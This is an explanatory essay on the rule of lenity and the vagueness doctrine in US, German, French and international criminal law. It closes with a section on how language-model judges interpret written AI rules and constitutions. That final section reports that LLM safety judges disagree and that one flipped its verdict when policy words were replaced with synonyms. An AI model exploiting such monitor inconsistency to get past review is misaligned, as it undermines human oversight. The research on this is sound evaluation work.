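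The Supreme Court heard argument on October 13, 2026, and its docket for *Kendrick Jarrell Beaird, Petitioner v. United States* (2025) listed no decision as of December 2. According to Balls and Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026), an openly partisan account, Gorsuch warned that deferring to the Commission would leave "a pretty big hole" in *Loper Bright*. Roberts doubted that *Loper Bright* was relevant to non-binding advice from a body in the judicial branch. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reported that some justices also worried about thousands of prisoners asking for new sentences. Questions at argument do not reliably predict votes, but these suggest that *Stinson* may survive in some form.

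Alito asked Beaird's lawyer how a judge would decide what counts as large without the commentary, and whether the judge would have to work out the average for all semi-automatic weapons. The question was hard because "large" is vague rather than ambiguous. A court applying lenity could hold that seventeen rounds is not clearly large, but it would then have to decide about twenty and twenty-five. A fixed number is a sensible way to resolve the vagueness, and choosing one is closer to making policy than to interpreting text.

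Some other commentary presents a better case for lenity, because the Commission picked the harsher of two distinct readings. One guideline ties the punishment for fraud to the "loss", which could mean the loss a defendant caused or the loss he intended. The Commission used to tell courts in its commentary to take whichever was greater, and in 2024 it moved that rule into the guideline itself.

### Commentary that shortens a sentence

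In *Stinson*, the commentary helped the defendant by excluding unlawful gun possession from the "crimes of violence" that lead to a much longer recommended sentence. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae FAMM in Support of Neither Party*, written for a group that campaigns against mandatory sentences, Matz, Anderson and colleagues argue that lenity should displace only harsh commentary.

Lenity makes commentary that favours the defendant unnecessary only if the guideline is unclear enough to trigger lenity. Suppose a guideline recommends more prison time for carrying "a weapon" on a ferry, and the commentary excludes pocketknives. A judge is 70 percent sure that "weapon" would include them without the commentary. If lenity requires grievous ambiguity, it does not help a passenger who carried a pocketknife, but *Stinson* does, because the guideline can bear the commentary's reading. She could lose that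 protection if courts stopped deferring to commentary altogether, as Beaird's lawyers mainly propose. She would keep it under their alternative argument, that courts should at least not defer to commentary that increases punishment.

This one-way rule looks opportunistic, and it fits badly with the argument that commentary escapes review by Congress, since a note escapes review whether it raises or lowers sentences. But criminal law has long treated mercy and punishment differently. A prosecutor may drop a charge and a president may pardon an offender without a new statute, though neither can create a crime. Letting the Commission reduce punishment more easily than increase it is at least consistent with that tradition.

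### Whether advice can be penal law

All of this assumes that lenity applies to the guidelines. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it does, and it can answer the question it accepted in *Beaird* without deciding. Most appeals courts applied lenity to the guidelines when they were mandatory, and according to Matz and colleagues most still do. The Fifth Circuit, however, has suggested that the rule no longer applies.

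Dick and colleagues rely on *Beckles v. United States* (2017), in which the Court held that defendants cannot challenge the advisory guidelines as unconstitutionally vague. The statute itself gives notice of the possible punishment, which for Beaird's offence was up to fifteen years. A judge may choose any sentence up to that maximum that the facts justify. Choosing a long one does not violate lenity, so it would be odd if following the guidelines' advice to choose one did.

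The reply is that judges usually follow the guidelines. Matz and colleagues cite the Commission's figures for 2019, when 75 percent of defendants received a sentence within the recommended range or a departure the guidelines allow. In one case they describe, disputed commentary would have raised the range from 27–33 months to 51–63 months. An appeals court can also reverse a sentence because the judge miscalculated the range. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Court treated the guidelines as enough like law that a harsher version cannot apply to a crime committed before it took effect.

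Neither of lenity's main justifications fits the guidelines as well as it fits a statute. Beaird had notice of a much longer sentence than he got, and Congress had plainly authorised that longer sentence. The remaining argument for lenity is that the guidelines affect how long people spend in prison, which is a good reason to read them carefully but a weaker reason to resolve every doubt in the defendant's favour. The case for lenity is strongest where a guideline still binds, as in the exception to mandatory minimums in *Pulsifer*, which depends on a criminal-history score under the guidelines. A judge who reads an unclear scoring rule harshly there may have no power to go below the minimum.

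## Davis: narrowing an unclear law or striking it down

Defendants cannot challenge the advisory sentencing guidelines as unconstitutionally vague, but they can challenge a statute, and if they win, the court strikes the provision down. This doctrine, called void for vagueness, rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process. It requires notice, so a criminal law is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it punishes. It also guards against arbitrary enforcement, because a law without a real standard lets police, prosecutors and judges decide for themselves whom to punish. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati law against people on sidewalks behaving in a way "annoying to persons passing by", which left police officers to decide what counted as annoying.

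These concerns closely resemble the two justifications for lenity, but the remedies differ greatly. Suppose the judge in the ferry case applies lenity and holds that the law bans only knives longer than ten centimetres. The passenger with the pocketknife goes free, but one who boards the next day with a twenty-centimetre hunting knife is still guilty. If the judge had struck the ban down as vague, both would go free, and so would everyone else with a knife until the legislature passed a new law. A court can apply lenity only if the law's words have a narrower meaning it can adopt. It strikes a provision down as vague when the words have no usable meaning. Legislatures in a dozen states have tried to abolish strict construction, but they cannot abolish the vagueness doctrine, because it comes from the Constitution.

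### The ordinary case of a crime

The Armed Career Criminal Act, which set the fifteen-year minimum in *Wooden*, lists burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies. It also used to have a catch-all, known as the residual clause, for any other crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, and the lower courts counted an earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun as a violent felony under the residual clause.

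To apply that clause, judges used the categorical approach. A judge had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine the "ordinary case" of his crime, and estimate how dangerous that imaginary crime was. Judges used this approach because the Act refers to convictions rather than conduct, and because the record of an old guilty plea may not describe what happened.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the residual clause. Justice Scalia, writing for six justices, thought that judges had no reliable way to identify the ordinary case of a crime and did not know how much risk the clause required. The first problem had appeared in a 2007 case about attempted burglary, when the justices had no basis in the statute for choosing between two versions of the ordinary case. The majority imagined a homeowner chasing the burglar and getting into a fight, while Scalia,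 in dissent, imagined the occupant yelling "Who's there?" and the burglar running away.

Justice Thomas agreed that Johnson should win but wanted to keep the clause. He reasoned that a shotgun in a closet hurts nobody until someone decides to use it, so possessing one was too remote from any injury to count. That ordinary narrow reading would have decided the case, but the majority understandably struck the clause down instead. Johnson's was the fifth case about the clause to reach the Court since 2007, and the first four had produced no test that worked for the next crime. Lower courts could not agree on what to consider. In deciding whether conspiracy was violent, some looked only at the danger of making an agreement, while others also considered the chance that the conspirators would carry it out.

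Scalia accepted that criminal laws can use words of degree. Dozens of these laws punish people for creating a "substantial risk" of harm, and he did not doubt that a jury could apply that phrase to something a defendant had actually done.

In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a similar clause in the definition of "crime of violence", the definition it had applied in *Leocal*, the drunk-driving case. Justice Gorsuch wrote in a concurrence that such vagueness leaves people to guess what the law demands and "leaves judges to make it up". The Federalist Society's *Constitutional Vagueness Today* quotes this passage and interprets the concurrence as announcing how he would treat vague laws in future.

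### A string of robberies

Maurice Davis and Andre Glover robbed a series of petrol stations in Texas with a short-barrelled shotgun. A jury convicted them of robbery and conspiracy to commit robbery. It also convicted each man twice under section 924(c) of the criminal code, which adds a mandatory sentence for using a gun during a "crime of violence". Those two convictions added at least 35 years to each man's sentence, 10 for the first and 25 for the second. Davis received more than 50 years in all and Glover more than 41.

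Section 924(c) defines a crime of violence in two ways. A felony qualifies if one of its elements is force or the threat of force, and the court of appeals found that robbery meets this definition. A felony also qualifies if it "by its nature, involves a substantial risk" that the offender may use force. Each man had two gun convictions, and the one based on conspiracy depended on this second definition because conspiracy has no element of force. The second definition was almost identical to the one in *Dimaya*.

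The government conceded that the second definition was void if judges had to imagine an ordinary conspiracy. To save the definition, it abandoned the reading that it and nearly every court had used for years, and proposed that a jury look at what the defendants had actually done. The majority and the dissent both accepted that this would cure the vagueness. The new reading would also have made the case easy, since one of the robbers had held a shotgun to a shop employee's side.

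In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the Supreme Court voted five to four to reject a narrower reading that would have saved the law. Gorsuch, writing for the majority, agreed that a case-by-case test might have been a good idea but thought Congress had not enacted one. The word "offense" appears only once in the definition. Everyone accepted that it means a type of crime when a judge asks about elements, and Gorsuch saw no sign that its meaning changed halfway through the sentence. The phrase "by its nature" also describes what a crime is normally like, not what happened on one occasion.

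His argument from history is at least as good. The 1968 version of section 924(c) covered guns used in any federal felony, and in 1984 Congress limited it to crimes of violence. Under the case-by-case reading, that limit would have done very little, because almost any felony becomes risky when the person committing it has a gun. The government assured the Court that an armed seller of counterfeit handbags would not qualify, but could not point to anything in the text that excluded him.

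The government also invoked the canon of constitutional avoidance, under which a court that can fairly read a statute in two ways, one valid and one not, should choose the valid one. The Court had relied on this canon in *Skilling* when it confined honest-services fraud to bribes and kickbacks. Gorsuch replied that the Court had used the canon to narrow criminal statutes but never to widen one. The case-by-case reading would extend section 924(c)'s penalties to people who commit a normally non-violent felony in a violent way. He thought that using the canon to reach more people would put it "at war" with lenity. He traced both lenity and the vagueness doctrine to Marshall's two reasons in *Wiltberger*. In his view, if Congress wrote a vague law, the Court's job was to treat it as "a nullity" and let Congress try again.

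### Kavanaugh's dissent

Justice Kavanaugh thought the majority had created the vagueness by choosing the wrong reading. The categorical approach made sense in *Johnson* and *Dimaya* because those laws attached consequences to old convictions. Without it, a judge would have to reconstruct events from unreliable records and find facts that the Constitution reserves for a jury. Neither problem arises under section 924(c), where the jury has just heard the evidence about the crime. More than two hundred state and federal laws punish people for creating a risk, and juries normally apply them to what the defendant did. He saw no reason to convict or acquit Davis because of what an imaginary conspirator would have done.

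He also had textual arguments. The Court had read the word "offense" in two senses within one definition before, in a law about domestic violence. The second definition refers to force used "in the course of committing the offense", which suggests a real event, and unlike the Act in *Johnson*, it does not mention convictions. He added that judging a crime by its ordinary case mostly repeats the inquiry into its elements. (Gorsuch answered that burglary has no element of violence but still involves a risk of it.)

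Kavanaugh thought that even if the text was a close call, avoidance required the case-by-case reading, because that reading was at least fairly possible. He ranked lenity last, as he later did in *Wooden*, after canons such as avoidance, so it could not change the result. Chief Justice Roberts joined the rest of the dissent but not this part, so only three justices accepted it.

Kavanaugh also denied that the government's reading was the broader one. Some people commit normally violent crimes without violence, and a case-by-case test would exempt them from section 924(c). Gorsuch conceded this in a footnote. Each reading therefore covers some defendants that the other does not, unlike in *Santos*, where "profits" was always better for defendants than "receipts". A court cannot choose the lenient reading of section 924(c) for everyone, because the answer depends on the defendant. Gorsuch's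 principle still works if it is applied person by person, so that a court may not save a law by punishing anyone the law did not clearly cover before. *Skilling* passes that test, because the honest-services statute had always covered people who took bribes. Davis and Glover had no such clear warning of the additional sentence.

The dissent's final argument was about the consequences of striking down the law. Prosecutors had brought tens of thousands of cases under section 924(c) in thirty-three years. Stanford Law School's *Vagueness Dooms Oft-Used Tool to Enhance Sentences* (2019) describes the section as a "hammer" for obtaining sentences of twenty-five years or more. Kavanaugh expected thousands of prisoners to challenge their convictions, which courts would have to set aside completely because section 924(c) defines a separate crime. Those who might benefit included a man who shot his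 wife on a camping trip, another who firebombed a tattoo shop, and attempted carjackers who hit a thirteen-year-old girl in the mouth with a baseball bat and fired an AK-47 at her family. Kavanaugh quoted an appeals judge who called it "nuts" that courts had to debate whether the attempted carjacking was a crime of violence.

The examples are powerful, but they make the practical effect look larger than it was. All of these people had committed other serious crimes. The convictions that Davis and Glover did not challenge allowed sentences of up to seventy years for Davis and one hundred for Glover, and a judge who sets aside a gun conviction can often increase the sentence for the rest. Gorsuch also pointed out that the dissent's solution would unsettle old convictions too, since prosecutors had obtained them under the categorical reading. Congress could restore the law for future cases by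 adding a few words about the "facts underlying the offense", as a House bill had proposed in 2018.

### Unsuitable objects on a ferry

Suppose the ferry legislature replaces its knife ban with a new offence, punishable by up to a year in prison: "No passenger may carry aboard any unsuitable object." Prosecutors win a hundred convictions, eighty for fuel or fireworks and twenty for other objects, including ladders and live geese. A passenger convicted for carrying a ladder appeals.

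The court would first look for a stable core, meaning a group of cases that the law covers under a rule the court can state. A few easy examples are not enough. Justice Alito argued in his *Johnson* dissent that a law is void only if it is vague in all its applications, but Scalia answered with a 1921 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly have been unreasonable. Fuel is just as plainly unsuitable on a ferry, but a court still could not tell from that example whether the test is danger, size or smell. "Unsuitable object" would have a core, much as "honest services" did in *Skilling*, if the legislature had copied the phrase from an older ferry code that courts had applied almost entirely to things that burn or explode.

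Next, the court would ask whether narrowing the law to that core would rewrite it. If the older code exists, the court can confine the offence to fuel and explosives, because that keeps part of what the words already covered. Without that history, a judge who read "unsuitable" to mean "flammable, or longer than two metres" would be making a new law, even if a sensible one. The prosecutor might instead try to save the law as the government did in *Davis*, by having juries decide whether the passenger handled the object dangerously. That test is clear enough, but it would convict someone who swung an umbrella at another passenger, even though nobody had thought umbrellas unsuitable. Gorsuch would reject the test for that reason, while Kavanaugh would accept it if the words could fairly be read that way.

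In close cases, the court has to consider who would be harmed by a mistake. Narrowing the law undoes the twenty miscellaneous convictions, while striking it down undoes all hundred. If the law had a core, striking it down frees eighty people who had fair warning and exposes the public to the risk of fuel on ferries until the legislature acts. If it had no core, narrowing it keeps those eighty in prison under a rule a judge invented after they boarded. The legislature can fix the first mistake for later voyages by passing a better law, but no new law can give the eighty their time back. This favours striking the law down when the court seriously doubts that the law had a core, but not merely because its edges are unclear, since the court can free the passenger with the ladder and keep the ban on fuel.

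### A marijuana user's gun

The Supreme Court decided *United States v. Hemani* under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. It is the most recent case in which people have reported a vagueness ruling, but the decision did not contain one. Federal law bans any "unlawful user" of a controlled substance from having a gun. Ali Hemani told federal agents that he used marijuana about every other day, and he handed over a gun he kept at home. Prosecutors charged him on those facts alone, and he faced up to fifteen years in prison. On June 18, 2026, all nine justices agreed that the prosecution violated the Second Amendment.

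The summary line of Martin and Totenberg's *Supreme Court sides with marijuana user who was barred from owning guns* (2026), an NPR story from the same day, wrongly adds that the Court found the law "unconstitutionally vague". Gorsuch's opinion for seven justices rests only on the Second Amendment, and none of the four opinions in the case discusses vagueness. Thomas, writing only for himself, raised a different objection, that Congress's power over interstate commerce may not extend to the mere possession of a gun. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026) correctly describes the decision as setting Second Amendment limits on the ban.

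The government had compared the ban to early American laws against "habitual drunkards". Gorsuch found that those laws applied to people whose drinking left them unable to manage their own affairs, were usually not meant to prevent violence, and normally required some kind of hearing first. The modern ban applied automatically to any regular user of any controlled drug, including a husband who often takes his wife's sleeping pills.

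Gorsuch objected that the law, as the government read it, covered too many people. That is a different fault from vagueness, since a ban on guns for everyone who has ever drunk coffee would be clear but would still cover too many people. "Unlawful user" does also have unclear edges. The government itself had narrowed the phrase to "habitual or regular" users, which still leaves doubt about someone who smokes once a month.

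The Court therefore did not have to choose between narrowing the law and voiding it. It stopped this prosecution and left the provision in force, without deciding whether the government may disarm addicts or people who are currently intoxicated. It also left open whether prosecutors could use the same provision if they proved that a particular defendant's drug use made him dangerous. If a later court required that proof, Gorsuch's objection in *Davis* would not apply, because the requirement would only reduce the number of people the ban covers. The court would still have to explain how "unlawful user" can mean a dangerous user.

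## The German blockade case and the Rome Statute

German courts have no rule of lenity. They protect people from unclear criminal laws mainly through Article 103(2) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, which allows the state to punish an act only if a law had already made it punishable. The legislature must therefore define crimes with reasonable certainty, much as the American vagueness doctrine requires. Courts also may not punish by analogy, which means extending a crime to conduct outside its words because the conduct is similar or equally bad. Marshall refused to do this in *Wiltberger*. The Nazi government had lifted an earlier ban on analogy in 1935, when it let judges punish acts that no statute covered if the acts deserved punishment under a statute's basic idea and "healthy popular feeling."

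The ban also covers judges who say they are only interpreting. In BVerfG (2011), the Federal Constitutional Court restated that a court may not read a criminal law to cover conduct outside the possible meaning of its words, and must judge that meaning from a citizen's point of view.

### One army vehicle

Section 240 of the German criminal code punishes coercion, which means using "force" or a threat of serious harm to make people do or put up with something. In the 1980s, peace protesters often sat in the roads outside military bases, and criminal courts convicted them of coercion. The courts treated the psychological pressure of having people in the way as force, even though the drivers could physically have driven on.

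In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Mutlangen* decision (1986), the judges split four to four on whether this reading broke the ban on analogy. Because the court could not find a violation on a tied vote, the reading survived. The split between the judges thus favored the state, unlike the rule Scalia stated in *Santos*, under which a tie between two meanings must go to the defendant.

The question returned in 1995, after five people had sat down on the road to an army munitions depot at Großengstingen and stopped a single army vehicle. This time the protesters won, by five votes to three. Sinn's *Nötigung*, a note on the later case law, sets out the court's argument from the wording. Section 240 separates the result, coercing someone, from the means, which are force and threats. Coercing someone already involves compulsion, so "force" must require something more. The court concluded that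 protesters do not use force if they are merely present in the road and affect the driver only psychologically. A model answer for law students at Humboldt University in Berlin adds the court's point that, on the wider reading, "force" would no longer limit the offence as the legislature had intended.

Ginsburg might have made the same argument about "tangible object" in *Yates*. But the German limit is constitutional, so while American state legislatures can at least try to abolish strict construction, the German parliament cannot tell judges to ignore the wording of a criminal statute. It could only change the wording itself, for example by amending section 240 to mention sit-ins.

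The decision also cast doubt on old convictions. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Aufhebung der verfassungswidrigen Verurteilung friedlicher Demonstranten nach § 240 StGB* (1995), the federal government answered that the existing rules on retrials could generally deal with them. It had no figures on how many people the courts had convicted.

### The second row

Six months later the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, found a basis for continuing to convict people who block roads. In BGH (1995), police had stopped three buses on their way to a banned Kurdish demonstration in Augsburg. The passengers then stood in front of traffic on the motorway. The court accepted that the first drivers to arrive might have felt only psychological pressure, like the army driver at Großengstingen. But the drivers behind them were blocked by stationary cars and could not have continued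 even if they had been willing to run people over. The court held the protesters responsible for that physical barrier because they had deliberately used the first row of cars to create it.

Under this theory, a protester who stops one car uses force only once a second car pulls up behind it, even though she does nothing more.

The Constitutional Court did not rule on the theory until 2011. In March 2004 about forty people sat down on a road to an American airbase near Frankfurt to protest against the war in Iraq, which the court's account describes as impending, although it had begun a year earlier. One of them was fined €450 for coercion and complained to the court. The Federal Constitutional Court (2011) found no breach of the ban on analogy. It relied on a general provision of the criminal code under which a person can commit a crime "through another". The first driver has to stop, because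 running over the protesters would be a crime, and his car then physically blocks the next one. The protesters therefore use force against the second driver through the first. The court thought that even a layperson could understand this as physical compulsion.

The wording of section 240 did not protect the protester, but he still won because the lower court had misjudged another constitutional right, his freedom of assembly. Coercion is unlawful only if the use of force is "reprehensible" in relation to its aim, and the lower court had counted his wish to attract attention against him. It had also failed to consider how long the blockade lasted, whether the protesters had announced it, and whether drivers could have taken another road.

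Sinn objects that the pressure on the second driver is psychological too, since he brakes to avoid a collision and never touches the barrier. The Federal Court of Justice has a fair answer, because a car would stop him if he tried to drive on, and a seated person might not. Sinn's other objection is harder to answer. The 1995 decision required physical exertion by the offender as well as a physical effect on the victim, and did not count the effort of getting into the road as exertion. The 2011 decision did not explain what exertion the first driver contributes by stopping his car. Verfassungsblog's *Eine Kritik der Zweite-Reihe-Rechtsprechung* argues that force must act on the victim's body and that the theory violates Article 103(2). Courts have nevertheless applied the theory to climate protesters from Last Generation.

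The wording limit thus changed the law less than it first seemed to. Most blockades stop more than one car, so prosecutors mainly lost the unusual cases in which only one car was stopped.

### Doubts that do not help the defendant

The maxim *in dubio pro reo* resembles lenity, but German courts apply it only to facts. If a court cannot establish whether a defendant sat in the road or watched from the roadside, it must acquit her. The maxim does not apply when judges are unsure whether sitting there counts as force, because deciding what a law means is their job. They consider the law's wording, place in the code, history and purpose, and adopt the reading they find most convincing, even if it is the harsher one, as long as the wording allows it.

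American courts distinguish fact from law in a similar way, but the rule of lenity gives defendants some benefit of the doubt about the law, which German defendants do not get. Germany's ban on analogy limits which readings a judge may adopt but does not determine which of those to choose.

France's rule sounds closer to lenity, but French courts do not take it to require the narrowest reading. Article 111-4 of the French Penal Code provides that criminal law is "d'interprétation stricte", or subject to strict interpretation. In 1912, under the same principle but long before the present code, France's highest ordinary court, the Cour de cassation, held that a person could steal electricity because it was a "thing" that passed from the supplier's possession to the customer's. Germany's highest court had refused to call electricity a "thing" in 1899, so the German parliament had to pass a special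 statute the following year.

Strict interpretation can still decide a case. In 2001 the Cour de cassation relied on it in refusing to extend involuntary homicide to an unborn child who died after a road accident. The California court had reached much the same result in *Keeler*, although California's code rejected strict construction and France's required it.

### All three rules in one treaty

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has both kinds of protection. Article 22(2) requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly and forbids them to extend it by analogy. They must interpret an ambiguous definition in favour of the person under investigation, on trial or convicted. Manley, Tehrani and Rasiah (2023), in *Mapping interpretation by the International Criminal Court*, treat these as three separate principles and call the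 last one lenity.

The drafters added the rules on analogy, strict construction and ambiguity one at a time. According to Schabas, in *Strict Construction and the Rome Statute*, the 1994 draft had an article on legality but did not mention strict construction. A ban on analogy appeared in 1996, and strict construction in a footnote in April 1998. When the Rome conference opened that June, the chairman of the working group proposed adding that judges should not read a definition to cover conduct "not clearly criminal under it". Within days the group had replaced this phrase with the sentence about ambiguity. The rejected wording looks more protective of defendants, since it would have covered vague terms as well as ambiguous ones and required clarity before a conviction.

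Schabas doubts that concern for defendants was the main motive. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had read its statute boldly, for example by extending war crimes to civil wars. Governments accepted some of these results but worried about what judges might do next, since they could also attribute such crimes to states. Schabas sums up the governments' message as "Don't ever do this again!" If he is right, Article 22(2) owes more to legislative supremacy than to fair notice, with governments in the role of Congress.

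### Bemba and the problem of purpose

ICC judges have seldom relied on the article. One of the few decisions it seems to have affected was a 2009 ruling in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops were accused of murder, rape and pillage in the Central African Republic. Before trial, the judges had to decide what state of mind the Rome Statute normally requires. Schabas reports that they cited strict construction in holding that neither recklessness nor *dolus eventualis* (roughly, accepting a risk one has foreseen) was enough. Because the evidence did not show that Bemba knew the crimes would follow, they sent him to trial only as a commander who had failed to control his troops, and not as a co-perpetrator.

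The judges also used strict construction to require a causal link between a commander's failure and the crimes, which the earlier tribunals had not required. The Statute makes a commander liable for crimes committed "as a result of" his failure, so the ordinary meaning of the words already pointed that way. The judges then softened the requirement by asking only whether the failure had increased the risk of the crimes. As in *Crandon*, the rule favouring the accused mostly supported a conclusion that the text could justify without it. (The court convicted Bemba in 2016, and the Appeals Chamber acquitted him two years later on other grounds.)

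Article 22(2) conflicts with the standard method of reading treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a court gives words their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's "object and purpose". A declared purpose of the Rome Statute is to end impunity for the worst crimes, so an argument from purpose will usually favour the prosecution.

The judges have disagreed about which approach prevails. In the 2012 *Ngudjolo* case, Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert wrote that Article 22(2) overrides the Vienna method, particularly its use of a treaty's purpose, when a court interprets rules on individual criminal responsibility. She rejected a form of liability that other judges had created by combining two forms in the Statute. In the 2016 *Ruto* case, Judge Chile Eboe-Osuji replied that Article 22(2) is itself part of a treaty and has to be read in the light of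 that treaty's purpose. He called it the "rule of lenity" and, like Frankfurter and Kavanaugh, thought it applied only when other rules had failed to remove the doubt. Both ICC judges were writing separately, so neither opinion settles the matter, but the court's practice is closer to Eboe-Osuji's view. The Appeals Chamber has upheld a broad theory of co-perpetration and found no breach of Article 22.

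Manley and colleagues tried to measure how ICC judges interpret the Statute by recording which of eleven elements of the Vienna method the judges used in ten interpretations, in what order and at what length. They found the practice "markedly inconsistent" and concluded that it may be incompatible with strict construction. Their finding is better supported than their conclusion. Ten cases is a small sample, and some concerned jurisdiction or whether to open an investigation, to which Article 22(2) may not apply.

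Prosecutors have also used strict construction. In 2015 the ICC's prosecutor cited it when she explained why she would not pursue an investigation in Honduras.

### When judges may change a crime

The European Convention on Human Rights also forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time, but the European Court of Human Rights allows judges more freedom than the German ban does. *Case of S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995) concerned a man who raped his wife in 1990, when English law still recognised a centuries-old rule that a husband could not be guilty of that crime. English judges abolished the rule in another man's case the following year, and a court then convicted S.W.

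The European court found no violation. According to UK Human Rights Blog, judges may gradually clarify a crime as long as the result is consistent with the essence of the offence and the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. English courts had been adding exceptions to the husband's immunity for years, so the court thought S.W. should have expected it to end. Jane Liddy, a member of the commission that first considered the case, disagreed. In her separate opinion, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, she accepted that his conduct could have been an assault but called the end of the immunity a fundamental change in the offence.

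Liddy seems right that this was more than clarification. The result is easier to defend on fair notice, since S.W. can hardly have thought his conduct was innocent, and judges had developed the immunity themselves. German courts could not have done the same, because until 1997 the German rape statute applied only to sex outside marriage. A husband who forced his wife to have sex could be guilty of coercion under section 240 but not of rape. No reading of that limit could have included a wife, so parliament had to remove it.

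### A pocketknife and an ice pick

Suppose the ferry passenger has the six-centimetre pocketknife and a twenty-centimetre ice pick in her bag. The statute bans "a knife or tool with a blade longer than ten centimetres". The judge is 70 percent sure that the ban covers every knife, whatever its length. The judge is also certain that the legislature would have banned ice picks if it had thought of them, but an ice pick has a spike and no blade.

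A ban on analogy protects the passenger from conviction for the ice pick, however dangerous it is, because the words cannot cover it. The words can be read broadly enough to cover the pocketknife, so the ban does not help her there. A German judge who found the broad reading more convincing would convict her despite the 30 percent doubt.

Under Gorsuch's version of lenity, she is acquitted on both counts. Under Kavanaugh's, she is guilty of carrying the pocketknife but not the ice pick, which is also the German result. If judges always adopt the best reading, lenity adds almost nothing to a ban on analogy. Article 22(2) would also protect her on the ice pick, but the pocketknife verdict would depend on the judge. Van den Wyngaert would probably acquit her. Eboe-Osuji would first ask what the ban was for, and a committee report about a stabbing might persuade him to convict.

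The German passenger could also invoke section 17 of the criminal code, under which a person is not guilty if she did not realise that her act was unlawful and could not have avoided the mistake. German courts rarely accept this excuse and expect people who are unsure to seek advice first. But a statute with two reasonable readings would help her case. If she succeeded, the court could acquit her without giving up the broad reading. Like the excuse Nam proposes for American law, this one would not help later passengers, because they could learn from the judgment before boarding that the act was unlawful.

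## Five language models reading the same rules

Companies that build language models write rules for them in ordinary language, and many of these rules are as open to interpretation as a statute. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a list of such rules and called it a constitution. Its training method, Constitutional AI, uses models as judges. One model criticises another's answers under a randomly chosen rule, and a model later decides which of two answers follows a rule better. Those decisions shape the model being trained, so its behaviour depends partly on how the judge read the rule, and nothing like a higher court reviews that reading.

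He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much such judges agree. They rewrote 56 of Anthropic's rules as commands, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." They then took 5,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot and asked five openly available models, yes or no, whether the chatbot's reply complied with a given rule. To save computing costs, they tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations and only the five most disputed rules on all 5,000.

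Their measure of disagreement was entropy. If p is the share of judges who answer yes and q the share who answer no, the entropy of their verdict is

H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q).

A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0. A four-to-one vote gives −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or 0.72, and a three-to-two vote gives 0.97, the highest possible with five judges.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The most disputed rule required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The models were unanimous on it in only 6 percent of conversations, and its average entropy of 0.81 implies that they split three to two in about half.

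Some of this disagreement probably comes from the rewriting. Under Anthropic's original rules, the task was to choose which of two answers did more for a value such as equality, while the new versions require every answer to support that value. The judges could not answer that a rule was irrelevant, so a judge looking at a reply about a spreadsheet formula has to decide whether it fails because it never mentions equality or passes because it discriminates against nobody.

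### Telling the judges how to read

He and his colleagues then gave the judges twelve interpretive strategies, one at a time, adapted from a treatise on legal interpretation that Justice Scalia co-wrote. Under the "narrow" strategy, a judge applies the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, as a textualist would. Under the "broad" strategy, it serves the rule's purpose even against the literal text. The other ten came from particular canons, which did not include lenity.

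To find the models' default, He and colleagues took the cases where Narrow and Broad led to opposite answers and checked which answer each model gave without instructions. All five models leaned towards Broad on average, but most leaned towards Narrow on a few rules, including one against toxicity, racism and sexism.

A "broad" reading here is one that is faithful to the rule's purpose, and it does not always cover more cases. For example, a purposive reading of the equality rule would pass the spreadsheet reply that a literal reading fails. But the models also seem to have favoured wide coverage. Their default answers often matched a strategy called General Terms, which applies general words broadly, and seldom matched Omitted Case, which does not extend a rule to situations it does not address.

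The table gives the average entropy for the five most disputed rules.

| Rule | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
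| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Naming a strategy usually reduced disagreement, and the best one for each rule reduced it by a quarter to a third. But no strategy was best for all five rules, and a few slightly increased disagreement. A developer who wanted the most consistent verdicts would have to choose different canons for different rules, as critics often accuse human judges of doing.

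### Newer models

The five judge models date from mid-2024 to spring 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared. Anthropic has also replaced the rules. Its January 2026 constitution favours good judgment over rigid rules, as *Living constitutions* (2026) describes.

Later models still disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of the time check 5,000 replies against the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Two models agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the replies, depending on the pair. One reply gave a simplified example of how a bank might score loan applicants. OpenAI's o3 treated it as financial advice that needed a disclaimer, while Claude 4 Sonnet found it acceptable as an educational example. The researchers designed the conversations to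 set two values against each other, so the models would probably agree more often about everyday conversations.

Some of the disagreement comes from inconsistency within each model rather than from differences in interpretation. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that when two different models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72 percent of the time. A single model repeating the task agreed with itself only about 80 percent of the time. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that rated an agent's conduct safe in all three runs, then unsafe after the researchers replaced some words in the policy with synonyms.

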